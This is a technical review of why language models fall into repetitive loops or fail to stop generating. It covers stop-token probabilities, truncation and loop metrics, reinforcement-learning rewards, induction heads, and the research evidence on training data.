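# Repetitive loops and unfinished outputs in language models: causes and remedies in reinforcement learning

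## How language models stop, and how failure to stop is measured

A large language model writes text one token at a time. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Most responses from a finished chatbot end about where a reader would expect, but sometimes the model repeats one passage until an outside limit cuts it off, or answers the question and then keeps writing. Both faults waste computation, and the first often leaves the question unanswered. They occur mostly in models at an early stage of training and in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

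### Generation and the stop token

At each step the model takes in everything written so far, including the user's prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A token $i$ with score $z_i$ gets

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Low temperatures exaggerate the model's preferences. Suppose that at temperature 1 only two tokens are in play, at 60% and 40%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, at 0.2 it becomes 88 to 12, and as the temperature approaches zero the favourite takes everything. Greedy decoding is that limiting case: the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way it appends the new token to the text, and the model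 starts again from the slightly longer text. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, no step in this procedure checks whether the latest paragraph duplicates an earlier one.

A language model's vocabulary includes a stop token, called the end-of-sequence (EOS) token or, in chat models, the end-of-turn token. The software halts when the model produces it. The model assigns the stop token a probability at every position, as it does every other token, and the effect of that probability depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it never picks a stop token at 40% when another token is at 41%. Under random sampling, even a small chance of stopping adds up. With a 1% chance at each step, only about 5% of responses would run past 300 tokens. So when a sampled response reaches 30,000 tokens, the probability of stopping must have been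 very close to zero at nearly every step.

Because nothing guarantees that the stop token will appear, developers also set a token limit. A response that hits the limit first is truncated, and many programming interfaces label it with a finish reason of "length". Some runaway responses come from setup errors rather than from what the model learned. Raschka warns that a missing marker in the chat template (the hidden formatting around each message) or the wrong end-of-turn token can make a model write both sides of a conversation indefinitely. It makes sense to rule out these errors first.

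### What each kind of model has learned about endings

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text, mostly from web pages, books and code. The endings it has seen are the ends of documents, and an answer to a question is rarely the end of a document, so the model is unlikely to stop there. It may not even have learned to predict the ends of documents. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) examined one model that often gave the right answer and then continued with irrelevant text. The paper traced this to how the model was trained. The stop token, EOS, made up 0.1% of the training tokens and was correctly placed between documents, but the training procedure ignored the model's predictions at those positions, so the model was never directly trained to produce it.

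Base models can still finish much of the time. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, 12.2% of its responses contained no final answer and 6.7% ended in repetition. Those shares rose to 22.4% and 13.1% with a sampling method that favours text to which the model already assigns high probability.

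A mid-trained model is a base model that has gone through a further stage of next-token prediction on selected material, such as worked reasoning, and has picked up the patterns in that material. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked the word "Wait", which reasoning models typically use when they start to recheck a step, through the training of one model. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens before mid-training and 4.03 times after it. Such a model has had plenty of practice in rechecking its work, but how the developers formatted the ends of the examples determines whether it has also practiced ending an answer.

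Instruction tuning gives the model direct practice at ending its responses. Developers train it on thousands of requests with suitable responses, each ending in an end-of-turn token that the model must predict like any other. The length of these examples also affects when the model stops. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites earlier findings that translation models gave too much probability to short outputs and stopped early, while image-describing models that learned from long captions kept going after they had covered everything relevant.

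A reasoning model must learn to end both its chain of thought, which is long and usually sits between special tags, and the answer that follows. Some models learn this through reinforcement learning. Others, called distilled students, learn it by imitating the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The students' training texts contain many restarts and second thoughts, and their loops differ from those of other models. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and counted loops of digits separately from loops of whole statements. Digit loops were about as common in the reasoning model Qwen3-8B (18.86% of problems) as in Qwen3-8B-base (20.57%), but statement loops were more common in the reasoning model, at 10.43% compared with 1.71%. A distilled student of similar size,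 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fell into statement loops on 44.86% of the problems. On the 2025 AIME, which was not designed to provoke loops, no model in the comparison looped on more than 10% of the problems.

### Three ways of failing to stop

In a verbatim loop, a model repeats the same string of tokens many times in a row. For example, a model asked to multiply 17 by 6 might write "17 times 6 is 102. Let me double-check. 17 times 6 is 102. Let me double-check. 17 times 6 is 102. Let me double-check," and continue this way for thousands of tokens.

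In a semantic loop, the model repeats the same idea in different words: "17 times 6 is 102. To be sure, ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, which makes 102. But I could also start from twenty sixes, 120, and take away 18. That leaves 102. Perhaps addition would confirm it." Each sentence is new and correct, but the response makes no progress.

Over-generation is when a model keeps writing after it has completed its answer. For example, a model asked for 17 times 6 might write "102. Exercise 2: what is 18 times 6? 108. Exercise 3: what is 19 times 6?", continuing as if the question were the first item on a worksheet. The extra text doesn't have to be repetitive.

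A response can move from one kind of failure to another. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a distilled student, to a problem about pairing letters into alphabetically sorted two-letter words. The model first explains in several different ways that each word is a sorted pair. It stops doing this for a while, restates the goal of the problem a few times, and finally repeats a single clause about the letters being in order, without end. Duan and colleagues found the same sequence when they grouped a model's sentences by its internal activations. The sentences began to cycle among the same few groups before any text repeated word for word.

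Over-generation can also turn into a verbatim loop. *ROSS* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that, after reinforcement learning on mathematics, kept restating its boxed final answer after reaching a conclusion. The average response contained 628 boxed answers. More than half of the responses reached the 16,384-token limit, and doubling the limit did not improve accuracy.

All three failures can end in truncation because a response ends only when the model produces the stop token or reaches the token limit. In some settings, loops account for nearly all the truncation. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, *SEER* (2025) found loops in 55.1% of one model's 5,000 responses and truncation in 56.5%. But a sound derivation can also reach the limit before it is finished. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared twenty published models with the models their developers had started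 from, before reinforcement learning. The starting models often failed to finish within tight limits, but with more tokens they solved most of the problems on which the trained models had beaten them by finishing. The repeated boxes in *ROSS* are a different problem from a limit that is too short.

### Measuring the failures

The simplest measure is the share of responses that are truncated, meaning that they reach the token limit without producing a stop token. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "clip ratio". Measuring it requires no judgement about content, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing the limit. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the truncated share of one evaluation fell from 9.6% to 3.2% when the limit rose from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, with no change to the model. The share also varies between models under identical conditions.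 *LatentMD* (2026) tested several commercial models at temperature 0 with a limit of 7,168 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit in about 12–13% of responses, which the paper links to repetition loops, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 never reached it.

A low truncated share does not show that a model works well. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) removed half the layers of two reasoning models, and nearly all the responses that then stopped normally were wrong. Zeng and colleagues also track the average length of the responses that stopped. During their training runs, the truncated share stayed below 5% for most models while this length rose steadily, which suggests real growth in the reasoning. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, however, the truncated share was high and the average length of stopped responses fluctuated. Its responses were gibberish in mixed languages, which average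 response length alone would not have revealed.

The natural way to measure over-generation is to count the tokens written after the final answer. This requires a recognisable answer, such as a boxed number, and a rule for responses that give more than one. The count can unfairly penalise a model that states an answer, checks it, and corrects it. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, uses a related method. It cuts each saved response at fixed lengths from 250 to 3,000 tokens and checks whether a valid answer is already available at each cut.

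String matching can measure verbatim repetition. The longest-repeated-substring ratio is the length of the longest run of tokens that occurs at least twice in a response, divided by the length of the response. For example, a 1,000-token response might consist of 200 tokens of ordinary text followed by a 40-token sentence that appears twenty times in a row. If the two occurrences may overlap, the longest repeated run is 760 tokens and the ratio is 0.76. If they may not, the run is 400 tokens and the ratio is 0.40, so a reported ratio needs to come with the overlap rule. A response that contains a program once as a draft and once as a final version can also score close to 0.5 without looping. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) uses a similar measure, the longest stretch at the end of the text generated so far that matches something earlier, together with the number of tokens before looping begins.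 *Demystifying OPD* (2026) compresses the last part of each response as a file-compression program would, since repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary text.

Pipis and colleagues mark a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 consecutive tokens (a 30-gram) appears in it at least 20 times, whether or not the copies are adjacent. A loop whose repeating unit is $p$ tokens long first meets this criterion after $30 + 19p$ tokens, which is 315 tokens for a 15-token sentence and 9,530 for a 500-token passage. They allowed reasoning models 30,000 tokens, so a loop with a repeating unit longer than about 1,577 tokens could never meet it.

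The results under looser rules justify the choice of 30 and 20. Pipis and colleagues applied those rules to the same AIME responses at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of responses that each rule marks as looping, with the n-gram length first and the required number of appearances second.

| Model | (30, 20) | (10, 40) | (10, 20) | (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 | 77 | 80 | 89 |
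| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 | 41 | 47 | 64 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 | 38 | 59 | 84 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 | 16 | 37 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 6 | 16 | 49 |

QwQ-32B, the teacher of the two OpenThinker3 models, loops in 4% of responses under the strict rule (30, 20) and in 49% under the loosest rule (10, 10). Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only the loosest rule caught and found that nearly all were false positives. For example, a model solving a geometry problem may legitimately write the same fraction ten times. The loosest rule also distorts comparisons between models. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than seven times as often as its teacher under the strict rule, but less than twice as often under the loosest. It also overtakes R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in how often it loops under the loosest rule.

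Making the rule stricter has a smaller effect. If a 30-gram must appear 60 times for a response to count as looping, the rate falls from 37% to 22% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 4% to 3% for QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues required only ten appearances for instruction-tuned models, whose responses are shorter, so their figures for the two kinds of model come from slightly different tests.

Other researchers define loops differently. *MamaReason* looks for a block of 8 to 32 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. *LZ Penalty* (2025) combines a search for substrings that recur at least 20 times with the verdict of a second language model, which is instructed to exclude text that is "merely repetitive". *Right On Q* (2026) instructs labellers to count a loop when a unit repeats about eight times in a row or the stuck stretch runs for about 1,000 characters. Repetition with small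 changes, such as a rising counter, still counts, but a finite list of cases or the same derivation in new words does not. For AIME responses, the paper reports a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These instructions exclude semantic loops, which string matching also generally misses. Grouping sentences by meaning, as Duan and colleagues did, can find them, but it requires access to the model's internals and a threshold for how similar two sentences must be.

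Response length can also distort measures of looping, because a longer response has more chances to repeat something. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tried three definitions of looping and found that all of them mostly tracked length, even after division by the number of tokens. As a result, a finding that fine-tuning had cut looping by a factor of 29 did not hold up. Holding length fixed in a comparison is safer than trying to correct for it afterwards.

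### Reinforcement learning in brief

The training described so far uses text written by other people or by a teacher model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, including those that loop. The model writes a response to a training prompt, called a rollout, and a program gives it a score, called the reward. In the simplest arrangement, which Zeng and colleagues use, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline that represents the model's expected reward. The training algorithm makes a rollout's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

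*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits EOS, which ends the episode and earns the whole reward. Stopping is therefore an action that the model can learn like any other. A truncated rollout ends without EOS, so the developer has to decide what reward to give it.

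Two algorithms dominate, as Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the reward from a partial response, and uses its predictions as the baseline. It also limits how far one update can move the model. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout, and let $A_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

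$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

so that with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, say, the algorithm gains nothing by raising the probability of a good token more than 20% in one round. (This clipping has nothing to do with the "clip ratio" of Zeng and colleagues.)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another:

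$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts stop with the right answer and earn 1, while six loop until the length limit and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each looping one gets about −0.58. Every token in a rollout is assigned that rollout's advantage, so the update makes the stop token more probable where the two successful rollouts ended and makes the looping text less probable. If all eight loop, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

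A single reward for thousands of tokens is a crude signal, but it can change how a model finishes even when the reward has no explicit term for stopping. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning on a set of games cut the share of truncated responses on separate reasoning problems from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average response length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on only eight problems made responses much shorter while accuracy stayed stable. Rewards can also make truncation more common. When Xin and colleagues added a reward that grew with response length, responses got longer, and by step 54 of training the length limit cut off 52.9% of them.

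### Two kinds of repetition penalty

The phrase "repetition penalty" has two meanings, which are easy to confuse because both discourage repetitive text. One is a change to the token scores at decoding time, while the model writes. The usual version divides the score of any token that has already appeared by a fixed number, or multiplies it if the score is negative. A value of 1 switches the penalty off, and *LZ Penalty* gives 1.2 as the standard setting. At 1.2, a used token with a score of 6 drops to 5, below an unused token with a score of 5.5. Variants subtract an amount that grows with each use, or forbid any token that would complete an n-gram already in the text. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also penalize necessary repetition, such as a recurring name, in the same way as a loop.

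In reinforcement learning, a repetition penalty is a negative reward for repeated n-grams. The training program usually computes it from the completed rollout, and it changes the model's weights through the advantage. Switching off a decoding penalty restores the old behaviour at once, but the effects of a reward penalty stay in the model and carry over to prompts and decoding settings that training never covered.

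## Why a loop, once begun, keeps going

A verbatim loop keeps going because the model predicts each token from everything written so far, including its own output. Suppose a model writes "17 times 6 is 102. Let me double-check." Its context now contains an example of what follows the words "17 times 6". If the model begins the same sentence again, that example makes the same continuation more probable. A second copy adds another example and usually raises the probability further, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement.

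Small rises in the probability of each token can make a loop last much longer, because a cycle repeats only if every token in it repeats. If each token of a 20-token cycle has probability $p$, the model completes the cycle with probability $p^{20}$, which is 0.12 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.82 when it is 0.99 and 0.98 when it is 0.999. The average number of tokens before the first departure from the cycle is $p/(1-p)$, or 9, 99 and 999 tokens for those three values of $p$. For a sampled loop to last 30,000 tokens on average, $p$ has to reach about 0.99997.

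Lower temperatures make a loop more likely to continue. Suppose the loop is a 20-token cycle, and at each position the repeating token has probability 0.9 and a single rival has the rest. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises 0.9 to about 0.975, and the chance of completing the cycle rises from 12% to 60%. Under greedy decoding, the cycle continues as long as the repeating token is the most likely one at each position, even if its probability is 0.3. A different token doesn't always end the loop, since the model can write one stray word and then return to the old sentence.

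### Early measurements

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed how much looping depends on the decoding method. They had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that appeared three or more times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings in 73.66% of texts. Random sampling from the model's full probability distribution produced them in 0.22%, close to the 0.28% in human writing.

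Holtzman and colleagues also found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including phrases made of random tokens. The model itself gave repetitive text a very high probability, so the loops were not a failure to find more probable text. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, meaning the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step, while the greedy texts had a perplexity of only 1.50. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing keeps departing from the most predictable word.

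Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words from Wikipedia. Only about 0.02% of sentences in it repeat the sentence before them, so the model had seen hardly any loops. They then took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the result to the model. For every copy, they compared the probability the model gave each token with the probability it gave that token in the original.

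After one repetition, more than 90% of tokens in all three sets were more probable than they had been at first. Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the sentence "I love oranges." The model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. With more copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off. The share of tokens that had gained probability and were also the model's top choice, and which greedy decoding would therefore reproduce, followed the same pattern.

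Real sentences reached high values faster than random strings did. In the appendix of *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, and the groups that began higher also ended higher. This helps explain why greedy decoding loops so readily, since it picks the most probable token at each step and so produces the sentences that reinforce themselves most strongly.

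Repeating sentences by hand, rather than watching natural loops, makes it possible to test sentences that the model would never repeat on its own. It also avoids the small changes and stray tokens that often appear in natural loops and make token-by-token comparison difficult. However, the results might not reflect what happens when the model generates its own text. The appendix includes one check on this, a loop about the location of a lunar crater that the model generated under greedy decoding. The probability of the word "located" rose with almost every copy.

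### The components that copy

Much of the research on how models copy concerns attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier position contributes to the current prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads in different layers that continue patterns. The first head marks each position with the token that came just before it. The second, the induction head, finds earlier positions marked with the current token and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the two heads make B more likely.

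This rule is enough to produce a loop. After the second "17" in the multiplication example, an induction head finds the first "17" and makes "times" more likely. When the model writes "times", the head finds the earlier "times" and makes "6" more likely, and so on to the end of the passage and back to its beginning. The mechanism also works on random tokens, which fits the rise in probability that Xu and colleagues saw with random strings.

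There is good evidence that induction heads help models copy. Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that switching off a small number of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing.

Other parts of the model besides these heads also contribute to copying. In the model studied in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the copying ability, and the rest came from other heads in the same group that did little individually. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that switching off the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three small models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off that layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position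 separately, did about as much damage or more. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which copying ability declined almost linearly as heads were removed, which suggests nearly all of them contribute.

The evidence that induction heads drive loops is weaker. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct argument in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They propose that induction heads come to dominate the output scores, leaving the other heads little influence. However, the paper has carried a withdrawal notice since December 2025, so support for the claim has to come from other work.

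Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared natural loops with deliberate copying in Pythia, a family of openly available research models. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter version the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences, and greedy decoding led to repetition in 82.5% of cases. Most cycles were around 25 tokens long. For each natural loop, they built a second prompt that contained only the repeating passage, written twice. Both prompts led to the same output, so they could compare how the model produced it in each case.

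In the natural loops, the model gave the repeating tokens a high probability from the first cycle, and most attention heads contributed to some degree to continuing the cycle. With the copying prompts, the probability started much lower and rose steeply, and a few heads produced most of the copying. Two heads contributed in both conditions, but they reached full strength about two cycles late in the natural loops, when the context already contained two identical passages. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins in some other way and then triggers the copying mechanism.

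Mahaut and Franzon inferred each head's contribution by translating its output into token predictions. They did not switch any heads off, so their results can't show that a loop would stop without the two shared heads. The results do show that loops become harder to break as they repeat. Top-p sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$, was much less effective at breaking loops when the prompt already contained several cycles.

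Other studies have found more components that respond to repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons" in the middle layers that tend to detect a repeating pattern, and others in the top layers that push the model to continue it. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the positions of these neurons with those of induction heads. Both peaked in some of the same layers of Gemma-2B, but their positions did not match closely in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found that strengthening internal activity patterns linked to repetition made models repeat more, and suppressing them made models repeat less. The effect was larger in GPT-2 small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B.

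These findings make it likely that induction heads help sustain verbatim loops, but not that they start the loops or sustain them alone.

### Training data or training objective?

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models copy so readily because their training text contains repetition. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by the share of 2-grams that duplicate another 2-gram in the same passage, divided each collection into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

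This correlation could reflect other differences between repetitive and varied text, so Li and colleagues also intervened in training. They randomly hid repeated 2-grams from the model's attention, a method they call repetition dropout, so that it had to predict the next word without relying on them. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the percentage of duplicated 2-grams in text written with greedy decoding after training on each collection.

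| Collection | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.05 | 38.33 | 9.78 | 3.56 |
| FreeLaw | 51.74 | 38.82 | 10.15 | 2.77 |
| OpenWebText2 | 73.96 | 63.43 | 25.24 | 4.53 |

The rival explanation is that the training objective causes the repetition. Next-token training scores each token separately, not the passage as a whole. It also uses only human-written contexts, so the model gets no practice at continuing from text that contains its own mistakes. Li and colleagues reply that repetition dropout removed most of the repetition without changing the objective. They add that methods designed to correct the objective work largely because they happen to penalise repeated words.

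A test by Li and colleagues only partly supports that last claim. One such method, ScaleGrad, changes training to favour words that have not yet appeared in the passage, and it cut duplicated 2-grams on Wikitext-103 from 47.05% to 12.49%. The figure was 17.53% when they applied the method only to repeated words, which make up 19% of the text, and 22.97% when they applied it to an equally large random selection of words. Limiting it to repeated words therefore reduced repetition more, but the random selection still cut it by about half.

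Repetition dropout is also not purely a change to the data, because it leaves the repeated words in the text and takes away the model's practice at using earlier copies to predict later ones. So the experiment shows that loops depend on a learned tendency to copy, which is consistent with both explanations.

The habit is useful because a model that can copy a name from one paragraph predicts the next paragraph better. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of certain words from an ordinary GPT-2 model, words tied to the subject of the passage became noticeably less probable, while the probability of grammatical words and fixed expressions such as "pair of" hardly changed. Repetition dropout accordingly made the model worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, raising its perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26.

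The training data and the objective probably combine to keep a loop going. Ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases, and next-token training rewards copying them. But people rarely repeat whole sentences, so the model sees almost no passages in which a writer repeats a sentence three times and then moves on. Its training therefore doesn't teach it that copying should become less likely at that point, though some other training methods do.

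Larger models and later training stages reduce repetition, but it still depends on how repetitive the training data is. Across the OPT family of models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then improved little, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, whose greedy output contained 47.79% duplicated 2-grams. This fell to 15.08% after training on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers with little repetition, but rose to 54.10% after training on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia text. Alpaca's answers are also short and end clearly, which may explain part of the difference.

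The training text can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same text differ. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, ran a simple test on 17 published models. Each run started from two random tokens, and the model repeatedly added its most probable next token while seeing only the last two. In four Pythia models, between 37% and 80% of runs ended in one token repeating forever, usually a line break. Two larger GPT-Neo models, trained on the same text collection, also reached the line break in more than half of the runs but almost never kept repeating it. The training text may influence which token a model reaches, but something else about the model determines whether it keeps repeating that token.

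Models in normal use see far more than two tokens, and Vera Zúñiga reports that the effect disappeared in four of six models once they could see 16. The test also compares finished models without changing their training, so it cannot refute the results of Li and colleagues. It does show that the text and the number of parameters alone don't determine the outcome.

### Loops in reasoning models

The experiments so far mostly used models that continue ordinary prose, but Duan and colleagues studied loops in models that reason at length. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 100 loop-provoking problems for each of seven tasks. Three are high-precision arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are Tower of Hanoi, path planning in a grid, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and logical paradoxes. The model is instructed to write out every step.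 In one problem, it must either list the 1,048,575 moves that transfer 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi or clearly describe the pattern.

Duan and colleagues count a numerical loop when a repeating group of digits fills more than 500 tokens. They chose 500 reasoning that no problem requires more digits. But one of their sample problems asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct decimal places are all zeros, so a model that writes one digit per token would count as looping for giving the right answer. Some of the reported numerical loops, though not the statement loops, may therefore be correct output.

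The table gives the percentage of LoopBench problems that led to each kind of loop in open models, at the lowest and highest of the three temperatures tested. All tests used a mild decoding penalty of 1.1.

| Model | Type | Numerical, T = 0.1 | Numerical, T = 1.0 | Statement, T = 0.1 | Statement, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-base | base | 36.28 | 18.86 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-27B | base | 16.57 | 9.14 | 8.28 | 6.00 |
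| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 49.71 | 17.71 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 39.86 | 18.29 | 7.43 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 29.57 | 13.43 | 7.14 | 1.28 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | reasoning | 19.71 | 38.86 | 33.43 | 9.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distilled student | 30.43 | 12.86 | 45.14 | 2.14 |

At the middle temperature, 0.6, every base or instruction-tuned model had statement loops on at most 2.86% of problems, while every reasoning model or distilled student had them on at least 4.29%. At temperature 1.0 the two groups' ranges overlap, and the rate for the distilled student in the table falls from 45.14% to 2.14%. Random sampling evidently prevented or broke most of its statement loops. Numerical loops declined much less at the higher temperature, and in Phi-4-reasoning they became more common.

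Six commercial services each offered a version with extended reasoning and one without, which allowed a closer comparison. Statement loops were more common with reasoning in all six, but the rates were low. The rate rose from zero to 0.29% for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1.37% to 4.86% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Reasoning also makes responses longer, so these figures don't isolate its effect.

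When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began a verbatim loop, its entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens, fell almost to zero. Duan and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations at the same word, such as "But", in successive cycles. The activations became more alike until they were nearly identical. Such similar activations lead to nearly the same prediction in each cycle.

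Before a statement loop repeats any text exactly, the model already cycles among a few groups of similar sentences, most of which express doubt or start a new attempt. One group included "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Words like "Wait" and "But" appeared unusually often just before the text began to repeat, and they received an unusually large share of attention. Duan and colleagues conclude that the model gets stuck and keeps restarting, and that this semantic loop then becomes a verbatim one. Numerical loops usually start more simply, from a calculation whose correct digits already repeat for a while.

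One proposed explanation for why the model stays in the loop is how it distributes attention over the text. The distribution is V-shaped, with much of the attention going to the very first tokens, almost regardless of their content, and much to the latest 128. This does no harm in ordinary writing. In a loop, however, the latest tokens are copies of the repeating passage (a 20-token cycle fits into the last 128 tokens six times), and the attention they receive grows as the loop continues.

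The V shape also appears in normal text, so it can't start a loop. The recent window can't explain a cycle of several hundred tokens either, because the previous copy of the next word lies outside it. Copying that word requires attention that reaches further back, as an induction head's can. Duan and colleagues did not alter the attention pattern to see whether loops would stop, so its causal role is still a hypothesis.

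Because the internal changes come before the exact repetition, they can serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier that turns the averaged activations of sentence $i$ into a score $x_i$, with higher scores for sentences that resemble a loop. They then kept a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in responses that don't loop. The total builds up over a long run of high scores, while isolated ones fade from it. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

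Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before exact repetition began, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is a serious limitation where loops are rare. If one response in ten loops, a detection rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 24% would make about three of every four alarms false.

Duan and colleagues also used the warning to interrupt loops by inserting an instruction to conclude and answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of 50 cases when they inserted the instruction after a sentence had appeared three times, and in 88% when they inserted it at the early warning. This improvement is consistent with self-reinforcement, since the context contains fewer copies of the sentence at the early warning, but the difference is only four responses.

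## Why base and mid-trained models run on

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop is hard to leave. The length of any response, looping or not, also depends on the probability of the stop token at each step and on whether the decoding method can pick it.

### Stopping as a probability at each step

Let $h_t$ be the probability that the model stops at step $t$ if it has not stopped earlier. The probability that a sampled response is still running after $n$ tokens is

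$$S(n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

If the stop probability is $h$ at every step, this becomes $(1-h)^n$, and the average length is $1/h$ tokens. The table shows how quickly the outcome changes as $h$ decreases.

| Stop probability per token | Average length with no limit | Still running after 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | practically none |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 44% |
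| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 92% |

With a stop probability of 0.001 at each token, only about one sampled response in 3,600 would reach the 8,192-token limit. Under greedy decoding, however, a response never ends if some other token is more probable than the stop token at every step, whichever row of the table applies.

Common sampling settings fall between these extremes. Suppose the stop token has probability 0.001 at every step and one other token has the rest. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 cuts the stop probability to about 0.00001, so the share of responses that reach the limit rises from 0.03% to 92%. Top-p sampling with $p$ set to 0.95 removes the stop token altogether whenever the more probable tokens already add up to at least 0.95.

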